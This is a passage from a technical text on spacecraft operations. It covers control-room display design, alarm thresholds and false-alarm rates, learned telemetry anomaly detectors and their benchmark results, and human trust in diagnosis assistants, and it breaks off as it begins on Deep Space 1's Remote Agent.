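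If the display also shows the expected values, a controller can see the missing 2 amperes four hours earlier. But someone has to calculate those values from the orbit and the planned use of equipment, and a mistake in the calculation will look like a fault on the spacecraft. A failed sensor's reading can also match the expected value by chance. On SOHO, a display of the differences between actual and expected values would have marked the stopped gyro as normal and the working one as abnormal.

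Alternatively, the display can show the three currents as two bars side by side. One bar shows the 16 amperes coming from the panels, and the other stacks the 10 amperes going to the equipment on the 4 going to the battery. The second bar is visibly shorter, by 2 amperes. Controllers don't need a forecast of how much current the panels should produce or the equipment should use, because the bars should match whenever all the current from the panels reaches the equipment and the battery.

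The gap could mean that current is leaking or that a meter is wrong. The falling charge may not settle which, because onboard software often calculates charge by adding up the battery meter's readings. A meter that read 2 amperes low would then produce the same apparent decline. The battery's voltage is better evidence because it is measured separately, so it should appear next to the bars.

Finally, designers can arrange a page around what the controller has to do next. For this fault, the page would show that the charge will fall to 60 percent in about four hours if nothing changes. It would also list equipment that the controller could switch off, with the current each item draws. Switching off equipment that draws a total of 2 amperes would stop the decline.

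### Displays built on physical relationships

The two bars follow the approach of ecological interface design, which makes the relationships that govern a system visible on the screen. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, base it on three levels at which people control things. At the level of skill, people respond to what they see almost without thinking, as a driver does when staying in a lane. At the level of rules, they recognise a familiar sign and apply a known response. At the level of knowledge, they reason from their understanding of how the system works, which is slow but the only option when a problem is new to them.

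An ecological interface should support work at the levels of skill, rules and knowledge without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task requires. A column of numbers requires unnecessary reasoning if the controller has to subtract 10 and 4 from 16 to find a shortfall. A gap between two bars lets the controller see the shortfall at the level of skill. A mark showing how large a gap calls for action supports the level of rules, and a diagram of how the panels, battery and equipment connect supports the level of knowledge, where the controller reasons about a fault that no procedure covers.

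To decide what to show, designers describe the system at several levels of abstraction. For the satellite's power supply, the highest level is its purpose, keeping the equipment running. The next levels down are the balance of currents, then the functions of generating and storing power, then the individual panels, cables and cells. A controller can work down through these levels to find which component is putting the purpose at risk, or up from a failed component to see what it threatens.

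This approach suits unforeseen faults because physical laws still apply to them. The two bars can reveal a damaged cable even if their designer never imagined one. But the bars need a meter on each main path, and one bad meter distorts the whole display. Many spacecraft faults also break no physical law. For instance, no balance of energy or momentum could have revealed that SOHO's operations team had left a command out of a stored sequence.

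Ecological interface design is also difficult to apply to space operations where people's decisions matter as much as physics. Oryschak, a US Air Force captain, used it in a prototype tool for managing space missions threatened by anti-satellite weapons. The tool was meant to improve operators' decisions and their situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. No conservation law governs what an enemy will do, so designers have to display other constraints, such as which orbits a weapon can reach.

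### Displays built on the controller's tasks

Designers of a task-based page need a description of the controller's work. *Cognitive Engineering Models* (Mitchell, 1993) describes the operator function model, which sets out what an operator might reasonably do in each situation. It divides the job into functions, and each function into subfunctions, tasks and single actions. An action may be physical, such as sending a command, or mental, such as comparing two readings.

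The model is a network of finite-state machines. Each machine is in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. Several machines can be active at once, because an operator may be watching one satellite while preparing for the next. After an event, the model gives a set of plausible next activities instead of a single prediction, because experienced operators do the same job in different ways and the same action can serve more than one task.

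For the battery fault, the function is to keep the satellite powered. The controller routinely monitors the balance. If the gap exceeds 1 ampere, the controller begins diagnosis, which requires the meters' status and the battery voltage. If the diagnosis confirms that current is leaking, the controller chooses equipment to switch off. The model shows the designer which readings each of these three activities needs, and software can display them when the activity begins.

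Mitchell developed this approach as an alternative to giving each sensor its own place on the screen. She also argues that general research on questions such as the best number of colours is of little use to experienced operators of complex systems, because a display has to suit a particular job and someone has to study that job. Her reason is sound, but her conclusion goes too far, since a controller has to be able to read a display before its organisation can help.

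A model of this kind is limited by its author's knowledge. Mitchell quotes R. B. Miller, an early writer on human factors, who complained in 1964 that people expected analytical formats to yield inspired insights even when "filled in by dunces". The model also describes only the events its author listed, so if an unlisted event occurs, the software may display the wrong readings or none.

### The Georgia Tech experiment

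Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested such a display in a simulation of Goddard's Multisatellite Operations Control Center. Operators there connected shared ground equipment to satellites, watched the data passing through it, replaced faulty components and disconnected the equipment afterwards. The faults were therefore in the ground equipment, not in the satellites.

The conventional workstation had three monitors and listed the state of each component along with counts of data blocks and errors. An entry such as "14897/143" meant 14,897 blocks and 143 errors, an error rate of about 1 percent. The operator could not tell from a single look whether data was still flowing, and had to remember the block count, look again later and work out how fast it had risen.

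The new workstation had two monitors, one for finding faults and one for dealing with them. On the first, a tap icon represented the data flow from each satellite and showed the worst condition anywhere in the chain of equipment behind it. Operators could open the icon to see each component. The second monitor displayed windows for particular tasks, with commands such as "Help Replace RUP3". This command made the computer search the equipment and satellite schedules for replacements for component RUP3 that no other satellite would need at the time.

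Saisi ran the experiment for a 1986 thesis and published it with Mitchell the following year. Twenty students took part over 12 sessions. The table gives mean results for some of the eleven measures.

| Measure | Conventional pages | Icons and task windows | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a stopped data flow | 312.4 s | 56.9 s | Yes |
| Time to deal with a slowed data flow | 398.9 s | 71.2 s | Yes |
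| Time to deal with a high error count | 356.7 s | 206.0 s | Yes |
| Time to deal with a hardware failure | 56.4 s | 42.5 s | No |
| Time to disconnect equipment | 22.6 s | 11.1 s | Yes |
| Needless replacements per session | 1.13 | 0.23 | Yes |

Nine of the eleven measures improved significantly, all except those for hardware failures and schedule conflicts. Mitchell's 1991 summary marks the result for hardware failures as significant and labels the times for all four kinds of fault as detection times. The thesis is more reliable because it is the original account. The label matters because the time taken to deal with a fault may include finding a replacement part as well as detecting the fault.

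The summary also lists results for a third workstation, labelled only "Windows", which did worse than the conventional one on every measure shown. Its mean time for a stopped data flow was 369.4 seconds. If it displayed the usual pages in separate windows, as the label suggests, newer display technology did not help by itself.

### How much of the gain came from the display

Saisi's new workstation both showed the data in a different form and searched for replacement parts. Students might therefore have dealt with a fault sooner because the computer did the searching, even if they noticed the fault no sooner than before.

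The search seems to explain only a small part of the gain. The new workstation saved about 256 seconds on a stopped flow and 328 seconds on a slowed one, but only 14 seconds on a hardware failure. In Mitchell's model, operators respond to a failed component by finding and installing a replacement. If they handled flow faults the same way, the search should have saved about as much time on all three kinds of fault.

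The old display probably explains the difference. Students could read on it that a component had failed, but they had to work out from changing counts that the flow had stopped or slowed. The new icon made this change visible. The fall in needless replacements also suggests that the icon helped students identify faults, because finding parts faster would not by itself tell them which component was faulty.

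This reasoning is indirect, and the search may have helped more with some faults than with others. To separate the effects of the icons and the search, researchers would need to test workstations with both, with each alone, and with neither. They would also need to record both when each person noticed a fault and when they fixed it.

The experiment favours the new workstation in another way. The researchers used the same model of the operator's job to design the windows and to define the job being tested. The students faced the kinds of fault that the icons were designed to show, so the experiment didn't test how they would handle an unexpected one. Experienced operators may also have learned to interpret the raw counts quickly. The result is still good evidence that people notice a change in a rate more easily when the display shows the rate.

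Help that leaves the choice to the operator may also be easier to accept than advice. Mitchell cites three other Georgia Tech experiments in which computer advice failed to improve performance, mainly because people did not ask for it or did not follow it. In a pilot study, one aid that automatically recommended the next procedure irritated its users so much that the researchers toned it down. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed from Saisi's, but an operator can check a list of available parts more easily than a single recommendation.

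### Later tests with NASA's satellite operators

Later experiments tested new tools on people who operated NASA satellites, so the objection about students does not apply to them. *Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) summarises a decade of this work by Mitchell's group.

In one experiment, eight operators at Goddard used both a replica of their usual interface and a new one called IMaC, designed to keep people engaged during long periods of monitoring. They worked through eight scenarios of about ten minutes, each with eight faults. Mitchell reports that they consistently performed better with the new interface and made significantly fewer errors in procedures. She also reports that one operator could do the work of two. In one sentence she writes that fault detection times were "higher" and detection rates "lower", but the wording is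 probably reversed, since it contradicts the rest of her account.

All eight operators preferred the new interface, and NASA added many of its features to the standard components for new control-room displays. However, the operators faced eight faults in ten minutes, or one every 75 seconds, so they had little opportunity to become bored. The experiment therefore can't show whether the design keeps people attentive through a quiet night, which was part of the design's purpose.

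Another tool, FIXIT, put records of past anomalies in a database that operators could search for cases resembling the present one. Operators had once typically stayed for 25 years, but turnover was now so rapid that they stayed for less than one. Because the records had previously hung in date order on clipboards in a separate room, old faults looked new to recent recruits.

Eight teams tested FIXIT. Each team consisted of a certified controller and a partner working for the experimenters, and dealt with four types of fault using FIXIT and four using the usual tools. With FIXIT, the teams were significantly faster at detecting faults, recognising them as repeats or variants of old ones, and choosing responses. Their diagnoses and responses were also more accurate. These results strongly support giving controllers past cases along with current readings, but only for faults that resemble those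 in the records.

A third project, GT-MOCA, showed operators current activities, organised lists of important events, and graphics of the system's state. NASA controllers found it useful, but it improved performance only on certain parts of the task. Mitchell also reports no significant difference between one person working with the computer and the usual team of two. This result is encouraging, but an experiment can miss a real difference, especially with few participants.

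The group also studied whether people could understand automation by looking at its display. NASA had built a program called Genie to run communication sessions with a satellite while nobody was in the control room. Georgia Tech observers attended 37 sessions in 1996 and 1997. Operators chose not to use Genie in seven sessions, used it only for advice in eleven, and let it run automatically in nineteen. In the first round of observations, a person had to step in during every session, and the results were similar in the second round, more than a year later.

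The researchers then built AutoPass, which did the same job as Genie but organised its work around the activities of human operators. Eight certified controllers watched replays of sessions run by each program. At unusual events, the experimenter paused the replay and asked what was happening, why, and how to correct it. Initial results showed that controllers were much more likely to explain a failure and suggest a change to the software when watching AutoPass. The improvement can't be attributed to the display alone, because AutoPass differed from Genie in how it worked as well as what it showed.

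Mitchell's group designed most of the tools it tested, and eight controllers or teams is a small sample. Larger studies are possible. Vargas compared three overview displays for industrial plants with 48 experienced control-room operators, who worked on a second task while monitoring. Satellite operators are scarcer, but several missions could test the same design and combine their results.

### Three-dimensional views and virtual reality

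Recent experiments have tested whether controllers do better when they can see the spacecraft's position and orientation in three dimensions. Buchner compared traditional displays with three-dimensional views, both on an ordinary screen and in a virtual reality headset. Before designing the headset displays, Buchner reviewed research on how to present menus and text in virtual reality, because there were no established principles for designing such displays for operational use.

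In the first experiment, people monitored a spacecraft but could not intervene. The three-dimensional views gave them better situation awareness than traditional displays did. Buchner measured this by questioning them during the task, which is better evidence than asking them afterwards how well they thought they had understood it.

In the second experiment, people supervised the spacecraft and could intervene. They performed better with the three-dimensional views and also rated them as more useful. Virtual reality brought no further benefit in either experiment. A mission that wants a three-dimensional view can therefore put it on an ordinary screen, where controllers can still see their other displays and their colleagues.

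Virtual reality was more promising for training. In a third experiment, people who had trained with it understood the situation better during later operations, found the system easier to use, and rated the training as more useful. A team could reasonably use headsets for training and screens for operations.

These results apply most directly to tasks such as approaching another satellite or pointing an antenna, where the controller has to imagine positions and movements. A three-dimensional model of a satellite would not reveal the damaged cable in the earlier example, because a current leak doesn't change how the satellite looks from outside. A model driven by data from SOHO's stopped gyro would have wrongly shown the spacecraft as steady.

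Buchner also tracked where people looked on a screen while they worked with an autonomous system. In statistical models, measures of gaze explained whether each person made the correct decision, but did not fully explain how much they trusted the system. Designers can therefore use eye tracking to learn which information people use, but they still have to ask or test whether people rely on the automation too much.

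In one study, people looked mostly at the left side of the screen. They may have done so because that side held the information they needed, so the result doesn't show that critical readings belong on the left. Separating the effect of position from that of content would require testing the same display with its two sides swapped. Without that test, designers can still use eye tracking to find readings that people consistently overlook and then try moving them.

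### Keeping the raw values within reach

Each step that makes known faults easier to see may remove a detail that controllers need to find an unforeseen one. Engineers found Voyager 1's failed memory chip by reading out the computer's memory, and no display designer in 1977 could have drawn an icon for that fault. An integrated display should therefore give controllers access to the raw data beneath it.

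The faults that a summary icon hides depend on how it combines the data. An icon that averages ten data links still shows 90 percent of the normal flow when one link stops. Georgia Tech's tap icon avoided this by showing the worst condition in the chain. But if the controller already knows about one failed component, a second failure may leave the icon unchanged, because it already shows the worst condition. A count of current faults beside the icon would reveal the second failure.

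Designers can also arrange readings in a tree, with the whole spacecraft at the top and single sensors at the bottom. Astro UXDS's *Launch TT&C Investigate Sample App*, a published design for satellite control software, passes the status of lower items up to the subsystem above them. A controller who sees a warning beside "power" can open that branch to find its source. This arrangement works well when a component has an obvious fault, but it would miss the damaged cable because no single item in the power branch is outside its limits. The tree therefore needs a separate entry for the balance of currents.

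A controller should be able to get from any summary to the readings behind it in one step. SOHO's controllers could not do this with the stored frames in their old control room. The detailed view should name each sensor and show the original value next to any calculated one. If an input is missing, the summary should be clearly marked as incomplete. Otherwise, a bar that lacks one meter's reading may look like a real shortage of current.

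Software that changes the screen to suit the task needs a similar safeguard. On Georgia Tech's workstation, the computer chose the first view, but operators could always ask for more. Critical readings, such as the spacecraft's mode and battery charge, should also stay in the same place so that controllers do not have to search for them when the screen changes. Pages organised by subsystem are still useful for the specialists who diagnose and repair each one.

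To find faults that nobody has foreseen, controllers need to be able to plot any parameter against any other, over any period, without asking a programmer. Their simulator practice should include using these plots to find a fault that leaves every summary normal, such as a meter frozen at its expected value.

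## Setting alarms and using automated anomaly detection

Controllers who can plot any parameter against any other usually start plotting because of an alarm. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in current practice, simple software raises an alarm when a value leaves its limits or matches a known fault pattern. Engineers usually find subtler anomalies by hand, which is expensive and error-prone.

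### Four kinds of check

The simplest limit check compares a value with a fixed range. Engineers can also change the range with the spacecraft's mode or situation, check how fast a value is changing, or check whether related values agree. The examples below use the satellite with the leaking power cable from the discussion of displays.

| Check | Example rule | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
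|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Battery charge stays above 60 percent | A battery that has drained | A charging current of 4 amperes that should be 6, with limits of 0 and 8 |
| Limits that depend on mode | Panel current is 12 to 20 amperes in sunlight and below 1 in shadow | Panels that produce nothing in sunlight | A stopped gyro that reads zero in safe mode, when zero is the expected value |
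| Trend | Charge at the end of each sunlit period falls by no more than 3 points per orbit | The leaking cable, which lowers it by 8 points | A sensor frozen at a normal value |
| Related parameters | Panel current equals equipment current plus battery current, within 1 ampere | The leaking cable, at the first check | Three meters that all read 10 percent low because they share a faulty reference voltage |

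On this satellite, the fixed limit on battery charge first triggers a warning 310 minutes after the cable begins to leak. The trend check triggers one after 96 minutes, at the end of the first full orbit.

The more sensitive checks need more knowledge to set up and can fail in more ways. Mode-dependent limits are wrong whenever the ground software has the wrong mode for the spacecraft. A comparison between parameters can raise a false alarm if the spacecraft sampled them a few seconds apart while both were changing. But fixed limits cause false alarms too, as on Deep Space 1, where temperatures fell below their limits simply because the probe was moving away from the Sun. Engineers can widen the limits, but then the check misses more faults.

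### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose software checks 1,000 parameters once a minute, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm. The software makes 1,440,000 checks a day, so it raises an average of 14.4 false alarms a day, or 432 in a 30-day month. If the spacecraft has one real fault a month and the software always detects it, 432 of the 433 alarms that month, or 99.8 percent, are false, because real faults are so rare compared with the number of checks.

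This problem is worse on larger spacecraft. Each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which measure the Earth's gravity, has about 80,000 housekeeping parameters, according to *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025). At the same error rate, checking all of one satellite's parameters every minute would produce 1,152 false alarms a day, or 48 an hour.

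Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes missed faults more likely. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the noise in each parameter follows a normal distribution and that the monthly fault raises one reading by five standard deviations for a single check.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms per month | Chance of missing the fault | Share of alarms that are real |
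|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 432 | 23% | 1 in 563 |
| 4.75 | 43 | 40% | 1 in 73 |
| 5.20 | 4.3 | 58% | 1 in 11 |
| 5.61 | 0.4 | 73% | 1 in 2.6 |

At the highest threshold, controllers could take every alarm seriously, but they would get no alarm for nearly three-quarters of these faults. Real telemetry often has more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the tradeoff between false alarms and missed faults is usually worse in practice.

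Engineers can instead require two bad readings in a row before the software raises an alarm. If the noise in successive readings is independent, the false alarm chance at the lowest threshold falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, or about one false alarm in 19 years. The software then takes a minute longer to detect a lasting fault and misses this one-minute fault. False alarms fall by less in practice, because a manoeuvre or a bad radio link can disturb many readings in a row.

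A better solution is to find a measure on which the fault stands out more. If it stood out by eight standard deviations instead of five, an alarm set at even the highest threshold in the table would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Comparing related parameters can provide such a measure by removing the normal variation they share, and so can comparing each value with a good prediction of it.

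### How a learned detector works

Many learned detectors use a model trained on past telemetry to predict the next value from recent values and sometimes recent commands. Software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, usually smooths the errors over several samples, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

For example, a tank's temperature might swing between 10 and 30 degrees on every orbit. If the model predicts 14 degrees and the sensor reads 19, the reading is within the fixed limits, but the 5-degree error is a strong sign of trouble if errors are normally around half a degree. The method works less well for a slow fault, because each prediction starts from readings the fault has already changed, so the error may stay small throughout.

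In 2018, Hundman and colleagues at NASA applied this design to telemetry from the Curiosity rover on Mars and from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. They used a neural network suited to sequences and a threshold that adapted to recent errors. According to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026), their method became one of the most widely used for spacecraft telemetry. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods, which they can test on far larger collections of telemetry.

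Other detectors find anomalies without predicting the next value. Some learn from examples that engineers have labelled as normal or anomalous, which works only if a mission has had enough anomalies to label. Others summarise each stretch of telemetry in a few numbers, such as its average and variation, and measure how far these numbers are from those for earlier stretches.

Researchers score detectors mainly on precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of detections that match a real event, and recall (*R*) is the share of real events that the detector finds. A common combined score is

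F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* ÷ (0.25 × *P* + *R*),

which gives precision more weight than recall because false alarms take up engineers' time. A detection usually counts as correct if it overlaps the event at all. A detector that flagged every moment would then score perfectly, so Kotowski's group multiplies precision by the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged.

### Results on the European benchmark

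The European Space Agency's benchmark contains 14 years of telemetry from one satellite and three and a half from another, with the names of the missions removed. Engineers and machine-learning specialists marked the unusual events by hand. Detectors train on the first half of each record and face the second half as a test. Kotowski and colleagues included an adapted version of the 2018 NASA method, with and without "pruning", a step that discards its weaker detections. On the first satellite, it scored as follows:

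| Version | Parameters monitored | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 6 | 0.148 | 0.894 | 0.178 |
| With pruning | 6 | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| With pruning | 58 | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |

Pruning removed almost every false alarm but left more than half the events undetected, as raising the threshold did in the earlier example. Precision collapsed on the full set of 58 parameters. The six-parameter and 58-parameter test sets do not contain the same events, but the unpruned version's precision also fell on the six-parameter test when the researchers trained it on all 58. They note that each extra parameter adds another chance of a false detection.

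The second satellite's record has 31 anomalies and 613 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but planned changes such as manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Nine of the anomalies fall in the test half, and no method identified them accurately. On the full set of parameters, the best method for finding unusual events of either kind was a simple rule based on five standard deviations, with an F₀.₅ of only 0.241. A detector needs data on what controllers have commanded to distinguish a planned reset from an unplanned one, and even with that data the two may look the same in the telemetry.

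Newer methods score much higher. The best one that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 learns which parameters influence each other. On the first satellite's full set of parameters, it reached a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.63 and an F₀.₅ of 0.78, but on six parameters it found about 1 percent of the anomalies. The comparison with the older results is also doubtful, because the new scores seem to count individual time steps, most of which are normal and easy to classify. The full-set precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 0.56 under the group's own formula for scoring whole events, but the reported accuracy is 0.98.

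*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry in a public competition on the first satellite's data. The method compares telemetry with short segments cut from past anomalies. It ranked first, with 0.931, on the part of the hidden test data whose scores entrants could see during the contest, but scored 0.853 on the rest and finished third. In a later analysis, the settings that did best on the first part fell from 0.929 to 0.853 on the second, while others rose from 0.856 to 0.900. A mission that picks a detector by its score on a few past faults can likewise expect its score on new faults to differ.

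The competition also counted rare nominal events as correct detections, so an entry could score well even if it raised an alarm at every calibration. The benchmark results here measure only an algorithm's accuracy, not whether a person who received its alarms would find more faults.

### Three years in a German control centre

Since 2022, the German Space Operations Center has used a machine-learning anomaly detector called ATHMoS on two radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. It analyses more than 1,000 parameters once a day, so it suits faults that develop over days or weeks but cannot replace a real-time alarm.

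ATHMoS divides telemetry into overlapping 90-minute windows, each roughly one orbit long, and compares each new window with earlier ones. It uses two models, one covering the past year and updated weekly, the other covering the past month and updated nightly. Each model produces its own novelty score, so a slow drift may soon score as normal in the monthly model but still score as unusual in the yearly one. The software gives high priority only to deviations that last across neighbouring windows, and it leaves those out of later training so that it does not learn a fault as normal.

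Helmsauer and colleagues report that the system found all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, but they do not say how many there were, how many alarms were false, or whether engineers would have found the same anomalies without it. Their main problem is false alarms. Some came from manoeuvres and maintenance, and others came from counters and from fuel readings that should only move in one direction but fluctuate slightly because of sensor noise. The team reduced the false alarms by writing separate rules for counters and for fuel readings.

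Engineers can also relabel a detection as normal, and once someone has verified the change, the models learn from it overnight or at the weekend. A few corrections are not enough to change the result for very rare events, so the team is developing software that suppresses new detections resembling those engineers have already dismissed. This should save time, but it could also hide a fault that looks like a manoeuvre. Suppression would be safer if the software also checked that controllers had commanded a manoeuvre at that time.

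### What the operator receives

A detector may give the operator only a score. A novelty score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of a fault, because the chance also depends on how rare faults are. A list ranked by score helps an engineer who has time to examine ten cases a day, but the most unusual case may be the least important. Many of ATHMoS's false alarms were mathematically novel but irrelevant to operations.

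The spacecraft engineers who helped design the European benchmark most wanted few false alarms and reliable detection. Next, they wanted detectors to identify the affected subsystems and then the affected parameters, so they would know where to look. They preferred an incomplete list of these to one with many irrelevant entries, and exact timing mattered less to them. Several detectors in the benchmark cannot identify the affected parameters, which Kotowski's group considers a serious weakness.

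Identifying the parameters behind an alarm is hardest when the fault is subtle, which is also when operators most need the help. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a detector's decision. Both worked well for severe simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults and less well for subtle ones. No operators took part in the simulation. Even a correct list of parameters shows only which readings are unusual, and an unusual reading can come from a working component, as it did on SOHO, where it came from the healthy gyro.

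Language models can add a written diagnosis. ESA has deployed such an assistant on two missions to help controllers look for the root cause of an anomaly, but ESA gives no figures on its accuracy or on how well controllers perform with it. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) describes a smaller model that JPL engineers trained on past problem reports from NASA's antenna network to classify new ones.

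*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail an assistant that follows a decision tree written by engineers to establish what the power system is doing, runs separate anomaly-detection software, names the likely fault and searches manuals for a remedy. On a test rig that reproduces a satellite's power system, with 17 types of fault, it located faults with a precision of over 90 percent. That figure again measures the software's performance and does not show whether a junior operator would recognise a wrong diagnosis.

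### Diagnosis assistants tested with people

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on human performance with an assistant called Daphne. Twelve people with scientific or technical backgrounds dealt with faults in the life-support system of a simulated space habitat. Each had five faults to resolve with the assistant and five without it. On average, they correctly identified, diagnosed and resolved 4.1 faults with it and 2.7 without it, and their rated workload was 46 with it and 66 without it.

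This is a large improvement, but the score combines detection with diagnosis and repair, so it does not show whether people noticed more faults. The participants were standing in for astronauts and knew that faults were coming. The effect on situation awareness is less certain. It was close to statistical significance in the 2022 abstract, but *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no significant change in total situation awareness.

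An assistant can also be wrong, and people may not adjust their trust when it is. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) gave each of thirty people one of three versions of an assistant, with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person used it once with explanations and once without. Explanations improved both performance and trust. Accuracy affected performance but had no significant effect on trust. With only about ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that operators' trust should not be used as evidence that a tool works.

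Showing how uncertain a diagnosis is may help. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal ratings of likelihood with numerical ratings accompanied by detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations helped most in those cases. The experiment changed both the rating format and the detail of the reasons, so either could explain the benefit.

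*Fool Me Once?* (2024) was a larger test of written explanations, in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 medical images with computer advice. Written explanations led them to rely on the advice too much. The most useful arrangement combined words with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the computer. A spacecraft display could similarly put the written diagnosis beside plots of the parameters it mentions, so that a controller can check one against the other, though the medical result may not carry over.

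Mitchell's older FIXIT experiment is still closer evidence than the Daphne work on how working satellite controllers detect faults, because it measured how quickly they noticed them. The Daphne experimenters gave people faults to work on, but a controller on a quiet night shift first has to realise that a fault exists.

### Why people ignore some alarms and trust silent ones

If each alarm in the earlier example takes ten minutes to investigate, 14.4 false alarms take up 144 minutes a day. A controller who immediately dismisses every alarm will be right 432 times out of 433. Controllers may therefore begin to answer alarms more slowly, investigate only those supported by other signs, or switch off the ones that most often prove false. Each of these responses is reasonable until the one real alarm arrives. False alarms also discourage operators from using detectors at all, and Kotowski's group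 cites them as the main obstacle to wider adoption in space operations. Repeated alarms for a single fault are nearly as annoying.

Controllers usually recognize a false alarm within minutes, when they look and find nothing wrong, but they may not discover a missed fault for months. The pruned detector, for example, had a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424. Out of 100 events, it would report about 42 and miss 58, with hardly any false alarms. A controller who judged it by its alarms would see an almost perfect record and could reasonably assume that the spacecraft was healthy whenever there was no alarm.

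Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. Raising an alarm's threshold tends to increase both because it reduces false alarms. But the alarm also misses more faults, just as operators become readier to rely on its silence. Designers therefore have to tell operators what an alarm cannot detect. "No alarm" could mean that the parameter is normal, wrong but within range, or no longer being checked.

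### Monitoring everything without sounding an alarm for everything

The NASA/ESA board wanted software to check all of SOHO's telemetry automatically, if possible. The battery regulators are the best example of why. Three of the four were disconnected for months, and people can't be expected to look at the same unchanged switch every day. Software that compared each switch with the position controllers last commanded would have found the disconnections quickly, and with few false alarms, since switch readings have little noise.

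A range check would not have detected the stopped gyro, because a reading of zero was within any sensible limits. The team needed a rule that required gyro A's wheel to be running in safe mode, or one that compared the gyro's reading with the thruster firings. Extending simple limits to all telemetry adds coverage, but engineers still have to think about particular faults.

Norman used alarms as an example of how not to inform people. He said that each instrument sounds a buzzer or flashes a message at its own single threshold, and that such alarms multiply and become unreliable. He wanted continual feedback about the state of the system instead. The false alarm calculation and the drop in precision when the number of parameters rose from 6 to 58 both support his warning. But continual feedback works only if someone is watching it, which nobody was doing for the regulators.

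Norman's warning and the board's recommendation conflict only if every check has to interrupt someone. Software can monitor everything and send most of its findings to a log or a daily list. An audible alarm is worth having when somebody must act before the next review and knows what to do. Findings that can wait belong in the log or list, which a named engineer should read so that they aren't missed.

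Limiting audible alarms to critical parameters also lets engineers make those alarms more sensitive. Suppose a team will accept one false alarm a week. With 1,000 parameters checked every minute, only about one check in 10 million can raise a false alarm, and by the earlier calculation the alarms miss 58 percent of the one-minute faults. With 50 critical parameters, about one check in 500,000 can raise a false alarm, and the alarms miss about 35 percent of the faults. The benefit depends on choosing the right 50, which engineers should do using the hazard analysis that guided the selection of telemetry.

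One fault can push dozens of parameters out of range, so the software should group alarms that start close together and show which came first. It should also show when each check last ran. Controllers often mute alarms before a manoeuvre, and a muted check looks the same as one that has found no problem, so the display should list the muted checks and the software should turn each one back on at a set time.

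## Supervising autonomous systems from a distance

Most alarms depend on knowing what a reading should be, and controllers of a conventional spacecraft know much of this from the commands they sent. If they told a camera to take ten pictures starting at 14:00, they can check for ten pictures and a matching rise in power use. A spacecraft that plans for itself receives goals and priorities instead, and works out the commands on board. Its controllers have to learn what it decided, what evidence it used and what it rejected before they can tell whether anything went wrong.

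### Telemetry without a command list

Engineers at JPL spent two years studying how controllers would work with an autonomous spacecraft. According to Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, a small change in the spacecraft's state or surroundings can lead to a very different sequence of activities that is still correct. If pictures are missing, the camera may have failed, or the planner may have given the time to a more valuable target.

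A planner can also hide a failing component by working around it, much as the 747's autopilot hid the effects of the failed engine. Suppose a rover's battery can supply 1,000 watt-hours a day and each activity uses 100. If the battery weakens and can supply only 800, the planner schedules eight activities instead of ten. The charge stays above its minimum and no limit check fails. The only symptom is the loss of two activities a day, which a long drive could also explain. To find the fault, power engineers must compare the battery's performance with a model's prediction for the activities that actually ran. Castano's group therefore wants the engineers responsible for power, heating and data storage to have an accurate record of what the planner did.

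Decisions not to act are harder to check. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) considers a probe that looks for plumes on Neptune's moon Triton and photographs any that its software detects. If the probe reports no plumes, there may have been none, the detection threshold may be too high, or the sensor may be badly set. The paper proposes software that checks such explanations against telemetry from many observations.

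Suppose a plume is in view on one pass in five, a working detector catches 90 percent of plumes, and there is a 5 percent chance that the detector is set so badly that it catches none. The probability that a working detector finds nothing is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 on a single pass and 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.137, on ten passes. After ten empty passes, the chance that the detector is at fault has risen from 5 percent to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.137), or about 28 percent. A sample of the pictures the software rejected would be more direct evidence, so designers should reserve some of the radio link for it.

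### How controllers followed Deep Space 1's planner

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1's ion engine, camera and some other systems for about 35 hours. It worked from goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the engine for at most 12 hours. It made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults.

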